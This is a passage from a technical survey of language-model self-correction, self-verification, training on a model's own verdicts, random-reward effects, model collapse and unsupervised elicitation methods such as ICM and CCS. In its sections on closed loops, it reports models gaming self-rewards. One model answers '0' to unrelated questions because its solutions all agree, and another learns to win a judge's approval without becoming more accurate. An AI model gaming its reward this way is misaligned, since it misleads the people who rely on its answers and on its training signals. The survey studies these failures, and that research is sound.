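| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On the logic problems, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong, as one would expect if they checked their answers against the formula. On the expert questions, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose anyway because they had so few right answers to lose. A model that scores 11 percent on questions with five options would do better by guessing at random, so these gains are not evidence that it can tell which answers are right.

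On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, revision helped more on the kinds of task that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and as needing more reasoning (0.54). In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no clear right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse.

Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer. Making several independent attempts and checking each one might do as well on the logic problems with the same amount of computation, but they did not test this.

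Proofs are another case in which the model can check each step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to verify proofs, which improved its proofs of olympiad problems over as many as seven rounds of self-verified revision. The system's own verifier did the scoring, though, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to satisfy it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a loop of verification and refinement built on less specialised, publicly available models also reached gold-medal level in 2025. These systems also generate many attempts, so their results do not show how much of the success is due to critique.

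### When the model sees the right answer

A critic has to notice that an answer is wrong, find the mistake and use that to produce a better answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) removed the first step by giving small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the questions that each had answered wrongly. Each model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that was not allowed to include that answer, and then tried the question again with the hint.

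Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Many hints were too general or contained contradictions, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it has the answer will also fail without it.

The test does not quite set an upper limit, because the model retried each question without seeing its first attempt and could not use a hint that gave too much away. The test may also overstate the value of the hints. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so luck could raise accuracy but not lower it. If a model got 40 percent of the questions wrong, and a plain second attempt would correct one in ten of those, accuracy would rise by 4 points without any hint. The experiment did not include retries without hints for comparison. Either way, small models seem to have trouble diagnosing a mistake even when they know there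 is one.

### Correcting others but not oneself

Larger models sometimes have the opposite problem, in that they can correct a mistake but do not try. *Self-Correction Bench*, which found the blind spot mentioned earlier, measured it by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same sentence appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

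1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's)

On average, models recovered from an error in their own text about a third as often as from the same error in the user's text.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7 percent of errors in its own text without the word and from 86.8 percent with it.

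The blind spot appears to come from the training data. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot, and their text often contains phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", which are almost absent from ordinary examples of good answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset cut its blind spot by 76 percent, even though almost none of them were about maths.

But researchers planted these errors, and the models would not have made many of them. In a further test, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own mistakes when the mistakes were presented as someone else's. For a model that is wrong on a fifth of questions, that would raise accuracy by 1 to 2 points at most. The models may miss the rest because they lack the knowledge, or because they hold a mistaken belief no matter who states it.

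*Self-Correction Bench* also tested "Wait" only after wrong answers, when reconsidering is always appropriate. An unaided loop has no outside signal of which answers are wrong, and doubt can make a model abandon correct ones. In Nee and colleagues' experiments, a user expressed doubt about a correct answer and asked the model to reconsider. Gemma 3 4B abandoned about 33 percent of its correct answers, SmolLM3-3B about 11 percent and Qwen3-4B about 10 percent. The models could reply only with a letter, so they could not write out any checking first.

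*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes removing the blind spot by having the model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's. The paper does not measure whether this succeeds.

### Two theories of why revision can work

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, compare revision to training. Training on preferences adjusts a model's parameters towards responses with better scores. When a model revises its work, the responses and scores are in its context. They prove that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can make the same kind of adjustment as it reads, without changing its parameters.

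Their proof uses a simplified task in which answers are numbers or lists of numbers. With two scored responses, one step amounts to

new answer = old answer + 2ηβ × (higher-scored response − lower-scored response)

Here η is the size of the step, and β is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the old answer is close to the lower-scored response. Suppose the truth is 10, the responses are 8 and 4, and the current answer is 6. If the critic prefers 8, then with η = 0.1 and β = 0.5 the answer moves to 6.4. This is closer to the truth than 6 and was not among the responses, which is how revision can get past the limit on selection. If the critic prefers 4, the answer moves to 5.6.

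The theory assumes a critic that is right more often than not. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but trained models may not have them. Wang and colleagues got their best practical results where a model can judge its own output fairly well. For one type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, self-checking cut the jailbreak's success rate from 95 to 2 percent.

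Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, explain revision without a critic that finds mistakes. They suppose that a prompt activates a hidden concept, such as "fair" or "stereotyped", and that the answer depends on which concept is active:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts c of P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

Suppose a model gives an unbiased answer 95 percent of the time when the concept "fair" is active and 30 percent of the time when "stereotyped" is. If an instruction to avoid stereotypes raises the probability of "fair" from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of unbiased answers rises from 69 to about 89 percent. In experiments, repeating such instructions reduced the model's uncertainty until its performance levelled off, which took about one round for multiple-choice questions and about six for making text less toxic.

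This account assumes that the instruction identifies the right concept. An instruction to be fair does, but an instruction to be correct doesn't indicate which date or sum is right, so reducing the model's uncertainty would only make it more confident in the answer it already favours. Liu, Mao and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of their study because researchers disagreed about whether revision helps with them.

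*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that improve their text can also judge it. Mistral 7B often made its text less toxic over several rounds, but its success rate at picking the less toxic of two of its own versions was lower than its success rate at reducing toxicity. This is hard to explain if the improvement depends on the model judging its text accurately.

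In the same study, Mistral 7B answered questions that invite answers based on age stereotypes. Instructing it to avoid bias raised its accuracy from 58.6 to 87.0 percent. The correct answer to every question was that the text did not provide enough information, so the instruction nearly gave the answer away.

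## What does a model gain by training on its own verdicts?

A model that revises its answers has to repeat the work for every new question. Training on its own verdicts stores the benefit in its parameters, so it can answer in one attempt. Qi and colleagues usually had the model write eight solutions to each question and judge each one 16 times. They labeled a solution good if it received ten or more "correct" verdicts and bad if it received six or fewer. The model then trained on pairs of good and bad solutions, sometimes for several rounds.

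For each pair, training lowers the following loss, where P is the current model, P₀ is the model before training and β is a constant:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

Here σ is the same function as in the probe's score. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the good solution and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to 0.22. The formula has no term for whether a solution is actually correct, so if the verifier mislabels both solutions, training raises the probability of the bad one in the same way.

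### Own verdicts and correct verdicts

Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two or three islanders and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. A program generates the puzzles, so each has one known solution and models are unlikely to have seen the puzzle before. They compared training on the model's own verdicts with oracle supervision, which follows the same steps but replaces those verdicts with a check against the known solution. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved in one attempt.

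| Training | 2–3 islanders | 4–5 | 6–8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts with feedback and revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, small puzzles then larger ones | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Correct verdicts, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
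| Correct verdicts, small puzzles then larger ones | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points, measured by comparing each result from training on the model's own verdicts with the best result from training on correct ones. When the training setups match, one round added 9.7 points with the model's own verdicts and 15.6 with correct ones. Training on small puzzles first and larger ones second added 13.8 and 22.3 points. In both setups, the model's own verdicts delivered about 62 percent of the gain from correct ones. This share is slightly overstated, because the results for the model's own verdicts use the best of several voting thresholds, and picking the best one required knowing the solutions.

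The order of the two kinds of verdict mattered. When the model trained on its own verdicts on small puzzles and then on correct verdicts on larger ones, it reached 53.3 percent, the same as after two rounds of correct verdicts. When the correct verdicts came first, it ended between 45.4 and 48.0 percent, close to the 46.6 it had after the first round. So on the easy puzzles, correct verdicts helped no more than the model's own, at least for the final score, and a developer with few correct verdicts would do better to save them for the harder puzzles.

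These gains came from training on inaccurate verdicts. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, an accuracy of 55 percent. Training uses pairs of an accepted and a rejected solution. At those acceptance rates, about 30 percent of pairs would rank a right solution above a wrong one, 20 percent would do the reverse, and the other half would contain two right or two wrong solutions. Correctly ranked pairs would therefore outnumber reversed ones 3 to 2, which over thousands of pairs is enough to move a model in the right direction.

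After one round, the judge's accuracy had risen to 72 percent, although the training pairs contained no examples of judging, only solutions. The second round still added just 2.6 points. Both rounds used the same small puzzles, and the model could already solve most of them by the second, so the better judge had fewer mistakes to correct.

### The effect of model size

| Gemma 3 model | No training | Own verdicts | With feedback and revision | Correct verdicts |
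|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

A puzzle with *n* islanders has 2ⁿ possible answers, so blind guessing would solve about 7.1 percent of the test set. The smallest model solved 7.8 percent and was close to the guessing rate at every puzzle size. As a judge, it accepted 16 of 50 right solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones. It had almost no knowledge to elicit on this task, and three of the four voting thresholds made it worse. Correct verdicts helped it, but only on puzzles with up to five islanders.

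With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model got 87 percent of the gain that came from training on correct verdicts, and on the largest puzzles it did slightly better than the model trained on correct verdicts (27.5 against 27.0 percent). These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling some distance below what correct verdicts achieve. How close a model can get by training on its own verdicts seems to depend on how well it judges and repairs its own work.

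Revision works here because it fixes more answers than it breaks, the condition given in the previous section. On 100 training puzzles, one revision step by the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones, raising accuracy from 59 to 74 percent. The smallest model fixed and spoiled nearly equal numbers of solutions.

The 12B result has limits. Its oracle comparison covers only one round, and the 4B model gained another 6.7 points from a second round of correct verdicts on larger puzzles. Correct verdicts also only choose among solutions the model wrote itself, and if all eight are wrong, no pair forms. Matching the oracle therefore doesn't show that the model has learned all it could. A larger model is not always a better judge, either. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3 to 19.4 percent when trained on its own verdicts and to 30.6 percent when trained on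 correct ones, so training on its own verdicts produced 16 percent of the gain from correct ones.

### From three islanders to eight

The 4B model improved on puzzles with six to eight islanders after training only on puzzles with two or three. None of the solutions to the larger puzzles was in the training set, so the model can't have learned them there.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the transfer from small puzzles to large ones could come from training making each step of a familiar procedure more reliable, without teaching a new method for large puzzles. Before training, the model solved 62 percent of the small puzzles and 10.3 percent of the large ones, about what one would expect if a large puzzle were like 4.8 small ones in a row (0.62^4.8 is 0.10). One round of training raised accuracy on the small puzzles to 70.9 percent, which predicts 19 percent on the large ones, and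 the model reached 17.5 percent. After three rounds, the same calculation predicts 25 percent, but the model reached 19.7 percent. Training on correct verdicts for small puzzles also falls short of the prediction (21.4 percent against 31 percent), so reliability on small puzzles carries over only partly, whether the verdicts are the model's own or known to be correct.

Qi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from repeated sampling. Over three rounds, the share of puzzles solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, while the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) stayed between 77.4 and 78.8 percent. They take this as evidence of sharpening, meaning that the model became more likely to give solutions it could already produce in 32 attempts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 32 blind guesses would solve about 60 percent of these puzzles. Their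 results on MATH500 are more convincing, since guessing rarely works there. Pass@1 rose from 75.8 to 78.3 percent, while pass@32 stayed at about 94 percent.

### Mathematics, science and code

Qi and colleagues found much smaller gains on tasks other than the puzzles. They trained the 4B model on its own verdicts about 20,000 reasoning questions, many of them without a checkable answer. It gained 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on maths problems with tables, but lost 0.2 on grade-school maths. Doubling the number of training pairs did not help, and it slightly lowered scores on two of the benchmarks.

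In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Tony Lee and Percy Liang of Stanford University got larger gains from questions from the same source. Their model also writes eight solutions to each question, but it then checks each solution in three ways. It reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original, then checks facts and logic, then judges whether the solution is correct. It runs each check five times and rejects the solution if it objects even once. The model then trains by imitating the solutions that pass, with no bad examples. The table gives the gain in points, averaged over two benchmarks in each subject.

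| Model | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

(The paper's abstract adds the two benchmarks together, so its figures for the 4B model are twice as large.)

Much of the gain came from the filter. A plain "is this correct?" check, also repeated five times, raised the 4B model's maths scores by 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Song and colleagues also found that filtering mattered when they kept only answers that passed three ways of judging. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the coding scores, unlike in the Apple experiments, which also trained on unchecked code.

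Using the same checks at answer time raised the 4B model's score on the 2026 AIME competition from 59.3 to 68.0 percent, but took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model scored 69.3 percent with one call. Training stored what the model could already have found by searching and checking for longer.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear from their headline numbers. Qwen3-4B started at 59 and 39 percent on the two maths tests, so it had more room to improve than Gemma had on MATH500, and its filter was stricter. *Self-Verified Distillation* has no run with correct labels, so training on them could easily have beaten training on the model's own verdicts by as much as it did on the puzzles. In both studies the smallest model gained least on maths or logic. The second study also used some outside information, because the researchers chose which version of each trained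 model to test using benchmarks with known answers. The AIME gain is three problems out of 30.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can score higher after training on its own verdicts even if those verdicts are worthless. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the higher-reward solutions more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned the rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on whether the answer was right.

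One explanation for Qwen's gains from training on random scores is clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Random scores push a probability up as often as down, but once it has moved more than, say, 20 percent from where it started, only pushes back toward the start count. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with probability 0.5 can leave its allowed band of 0.4 to 0.6 at either end. A token with probability 0.85 has a band of 0.68 to 1.02, and because a probability can't exceed 1, it can only leave at the bottom. Below the band only upward pushes count, so the average push is upward. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already does confidently. Qwen, for example, often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of its solutions that did this rose from 65 percent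 to more than 90. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually gained nothing from random scores.

Wu and colleagues think the training mostly brought out the model's memory of the test. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, and it answered 53.6 percent of these unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen completed none of the problems. When the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and random ones made training unstable. They also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low because the test wrapped each question in a chat format the model had not learned. Much of its apparent progress was a return to the score it already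 got without that format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects both explanations. It reports that none of its training sets appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this does not address the finding that Qwen can recite the test. It attributes the gains to model strength, since an accurate model writes fewer wrong solutions that a random score could reward.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more specialised text. They trained both on identical solutions with identical random scores. When the earlier version had written the solutions, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 and the later version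 gained 13.7. Because everything else was the same, the difference must lie in the model being trained.

The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so memorised answers cannot explain these gains. The researchers also replaced every training question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. One model's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, its accuracy never exceeded 23 percent.

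Those high scores come from the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. Across twelve later versions of the model, the mean change from training with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions had a mean gain above 10 points.

Mao and colleagues prove that a reward drawn by coin toss has zero mutual information with whether a solution is correct, given everything that came before. The improvement must therefore come from the model's parameters and the prompts. This makes it elicitation, whether the model recovers a memorised answer or a half-formed skill in arithmetic. Mao and colleagues describe the skill as information that training makes usable, in Xu and colleagues' sense.

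Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and it notes that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. In a closed loop, therefore, a higher score does not show that the model's verdicts were any good. Comparing it with the score from a run on random verdicts would show how much of the gain came from the model's own verdicts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also lists random rewards and contaminated tests among the possible sources of progress without labels, and says it is still unclear when such training works.

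### How closed loops decay

Models trained on their predecessors' output tend to get worse with each generation, an effect researchers call model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first because a finite sample often misses them, which leaves them out of the next model's training data.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. Someone estimates an average from one batch of real measurements. In each later round, a new batch comes from the current estimate plus fresh noise, and the new estimate is the mean of all batches so far. If Y is the estimate and U the noise, then

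Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ / t

Each round adds a smaller error than the last, but the errors never cancel. The variance grows to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first estimate, a sum that approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. Stopping after the first batch would have given a better estimate than continuing.

If at least half of each batch is real data, the variance after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as it would with real data alone. With 90 percent model-made data it shrinks only as 1/t^0.2, so 100 rounds cut it by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100. For classifiers, Amin and colleagues prove that ordinary fitting can stall once more than half of the labels come from earlier models. Other learning algorithms still converge on the truth, but only if some true labels keep arriving, which doesn't happen in a closed loop.

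This theory describes imitation, whereas a loop with verdicts also selects among the model's outputs, which is why Qi and colleagues could see three rounds of improvement. Imitation alone can help for a while. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text it had generated from an empty prompt. With the most varied samples, the model's grade-school maths score jumped early, then fell back toward its starting point. Llama 3.2 1B gained nothing on maths and got worse at code. Text from Qwen3-8B, a larger and more capable model, helped Qwen2.5-0.5B less than its own text did, which suggests that the training brought out abilities the model already had.

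Training on solutions the model selects itself can also make it worse, because it can learn to satisfy the score without being right. A common self-reward gives a point to each solution that agrees with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model's most likely answer to a probability of 1 whether or not it is right. Under such a reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) ended up answering "0" to unrelated science questions, which earned the full reward because all its solutions agreed. In one case it worked out the correct mass of sugar, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning and then gave 0 as its final answer.

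A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to write more convincing solutions without becoming more accurate. Zhou trained small Qwen3 models, with their reasoning suppressed, on the verdicts of a judge that saw no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, its rate of wrong acceptances stayed at zero throughout training.

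By contrast, the judge that Li and colleagues trained on its own verdicts became steadily harsher. It decided whether a reply met the user's requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format.

A small bias is enough to cause this drift if it recurs. If each round of training lowered the odds of acceptance by 40 percent, a judge that initially accepted 70 percent of replies would accept 58 percent after one round and 15 percent after five. The first drop might look like stricter quality control. Li and colleagues mention the experiment as ongoing work and give no acceptance rates, so the speed of the drift is unknown.

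Such drift does not always appear during an experiment. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one component writes tasks, another solves them and a judge scores the results. The judge adapted during training, and its accuracy on a standard test of judging rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. It improved most on pairs in which the better answer was the plainer one. This judge was already very accurate before training, whereas Li and colleagues' judge had to guess the standard it was applying.

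## Can consistency among a model's own answers stand in for truth?

A model that filters its own solutions usually judges them one at a time, but it can also reward itself for consistency across questions. True answers to many questions support one another, while random mistakes seldom do. A model might therefore find the true answers by searching for the set in which each answer best predicts the rest. Agreement among repeated samples is a narrower test because it covers a single question.

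### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this idea into a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a pretrained model and a pile of claims, such as "this solution to the problem is correct", and labels each claim true or false without seeing any correct labels. The score of a whole set of labels D is

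U(D) = α × [sum over i of log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims)] − (number of contradictions)

The first part, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, measures the probability the model assigns to each label when the other labelled claims are in the prompt. The second part applies simple consistency checks, such as the rule that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. The checks matter because labelling every claim true would also make each label easy to predict. The constant α, between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

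Their illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules allow four labellings. Two mix standards, for example by favouring honesty and cheating. The other two each follow one standard, favouring either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The rules alone cannot separate these two, but the model should prefer honesty and correct code because of what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

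There are too many possible labellings of 2,560 claims to try them all, so ICM uses a search. It gives random labels to about eight claims, then repeatedly picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, ICM changes the two conflicting labels to the permitted combination with the highest score, U. It keeps any change that raises U. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks. A change that lowers U by 2 is kept 82 percent of the time at the start and about 21 percent after 1,000 steps, which lets the search undo early mistakes. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

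Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and tested them on new claims:

| Task | Untrained model | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

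The human labels that ICM beat on Alpaca were noisy, because they recorded only one opinion per pair. ICM also beat people at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people.

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet. A variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers used those labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model built from production-grade human labels. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus then graded both assistants. Their average scores matched, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. The human-labelled reward model did better on a standard benchmark, so the tie may make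 ICM look better than it is.

ICM did no better than chance when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because the model had no way to infer this preference. Anthropic lists long inputs as a second limit, because the original method has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt. The Claude experiment avoided this by fine-tuning the model on the other labels.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

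Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM account for its gains. Showing the model a few claims with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so they must help by making the task clear. A method that uses little compute, feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. Most of ICM's gain on these tasks therefore doesn't need its compute-heavy search for mutually predictable labels, although feeding predictions back probably also raises mutual predictability.

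They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA result. Wen and colleagues describe the rule for that benchmark as "two different answers cannot both be true", but the implementation grouped answers by their correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. The method had to give all four the same label, so a model that knew London was wrong would also label the other three correctly. The grouping gave the method outside information about the correct labels, so the 90.9 percent result did not come from the model's own judgments alone.

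Attempts to rerun ICM went badly. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had finished labeling 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have required knowing the correct labels.

When the training set grew from 2,000 claims to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs on correct labels taught the model something new. ICM was too slow to include, but the faster methods behaved as one would expect if they could only elicit what the model already knew and had exhausted it.

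### Coherence and short descriptions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The probability of each answer is conditional on the answers before it. If the model's probabilities follow the rules of probability exactly, the order of the questions makes no difference, though in real models this holds only roughly. ICM uses a similar quantity, in which the probability of each answer is conditional on all the others.

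An efficient code can store something of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A set of answers with a coherence of −10 therefore takes about 10 bits to write down for a reader who has the model, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. Answers that follow from one principle take fewer bits to describe than unrelated mistakes, which have to be described one by one.

The most coherent set of answers may not have the most correct ones. In one example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over four other pairs, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both. But mustard has a total probability of 0.35 for burgers, as does ketchup for fries, so choosing each condiment separately would give more correct answers on average.

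To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues pick a question, have the model answer it again with its other answers in the prompt, and repeat. On sets of 100 grade-school maths problems, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 24.9 to 35.6 percent over 40 rounds. On new problems, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent. The model's developer reports 44.4 percent on the same benchmark with a different prompt, so the method did not exceed the model's known ability.

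Their main theorem concerns a learner that also has N correctly labelled questions. It picks the set of answers with the best accuracy on those questions after subtracting a penalty for description length. If the true answers take L bits to describe under the model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 77 percent if the true answers take 10 bits to encode and 59 percent if they take 40. It therefore depends heavily on the model's prior, meaning its starting probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in a worst-case sense, the best prior is the one closest to the process that generated the data. They take a pretrained language model to be the closest available, because it learned from the largest sample. They note that this choice optimises a lower bound, and that they have not compared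 coherence with other penalties in practice.

With no labels, N is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. For that case, the paper offers only a conjecture that pretraining has already done the job of the labels.

### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu and colleagues attribute a model's ability to improve without supervision to its pretraining. People wrote the text, much of what they wrote was true, and the model's probabilities reflect that. On this account, coherence methods use supervision already present in the pretraining text, so they elicit knowledge rather than add it. The data processing inequality limits them as it does any other closed loop, although the most coherent answers can still be better than the model's first ones.

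Further training on human preferences seems to weaken the link between consistency and truth. Qiu and colleagues scored eight models' answers to research questions for coherence and compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers. Using a larger model to supply the prior improved the match most with pretrained models and least with chat models. LMArena ratings measure popularity as well as accuracy, and eight models is a small sample. But *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* similarly reports that making a model's judgements more consistent works better as pretrained judges get larger and worse as instruction-tuned judges get larger.

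Another limit of the theorem is that "accuracy" means agreement with the process that produced the data. This is close to truth for arithmetic, but on subjects that many people get wrong, a prior that matched the text perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

### The objection that many things are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made the main objection before ICM existed. Their target was contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method that looks for truth in a model's hidden states. It presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p_yes and p_no. The probe should be confident, and the two should add up to 1:

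loss = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + [min(p_yes, p_no)]²

A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would have a loss of zero, but so would a probe that detected any other property that some questions have and others lack, such as ending in a particular word. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, the probe can output p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h. The first bracket is then h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is zero. The second is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero.

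This proves that such probes exist, but training might still find the right one. The experiments suggest that it finds whichever property stands out most. In one experiment, Chinchilla 70B classified film reviews as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods dropped to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect which word had been added. When the prompt instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism and always mislabelled texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers for companies, while doing well on other topics.

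Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Alice probe may only have checked whether two words in the prompt matched, but they expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and their beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. A method that looks for consistency may therefore find the beliefs of a character the model is simulating.

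Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability is a stricter requirement than the conditions in CCS. ICM scored 77.0 percent on the maths solutions, against 67.0 for CCS. The requirement would rule out an arbitrary labelling but not a popular misconception.

### Two consistent accounts of the seasons

The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, but the Earth is closest in January.

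| Claim | Truth | Misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun | false | true |
| The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons | true | false |
| The Earth is farther from the Sun in January than in July | false | true |

Suppose 40 percent of the people who write about this know the astronomy and 60 percent hold the misconception, and that each of them labels any one claim in line with their view 95 percent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the two labellings the following joint probabilities:

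truth: 0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × 0.05³ = 0.343, or 1.5 bits

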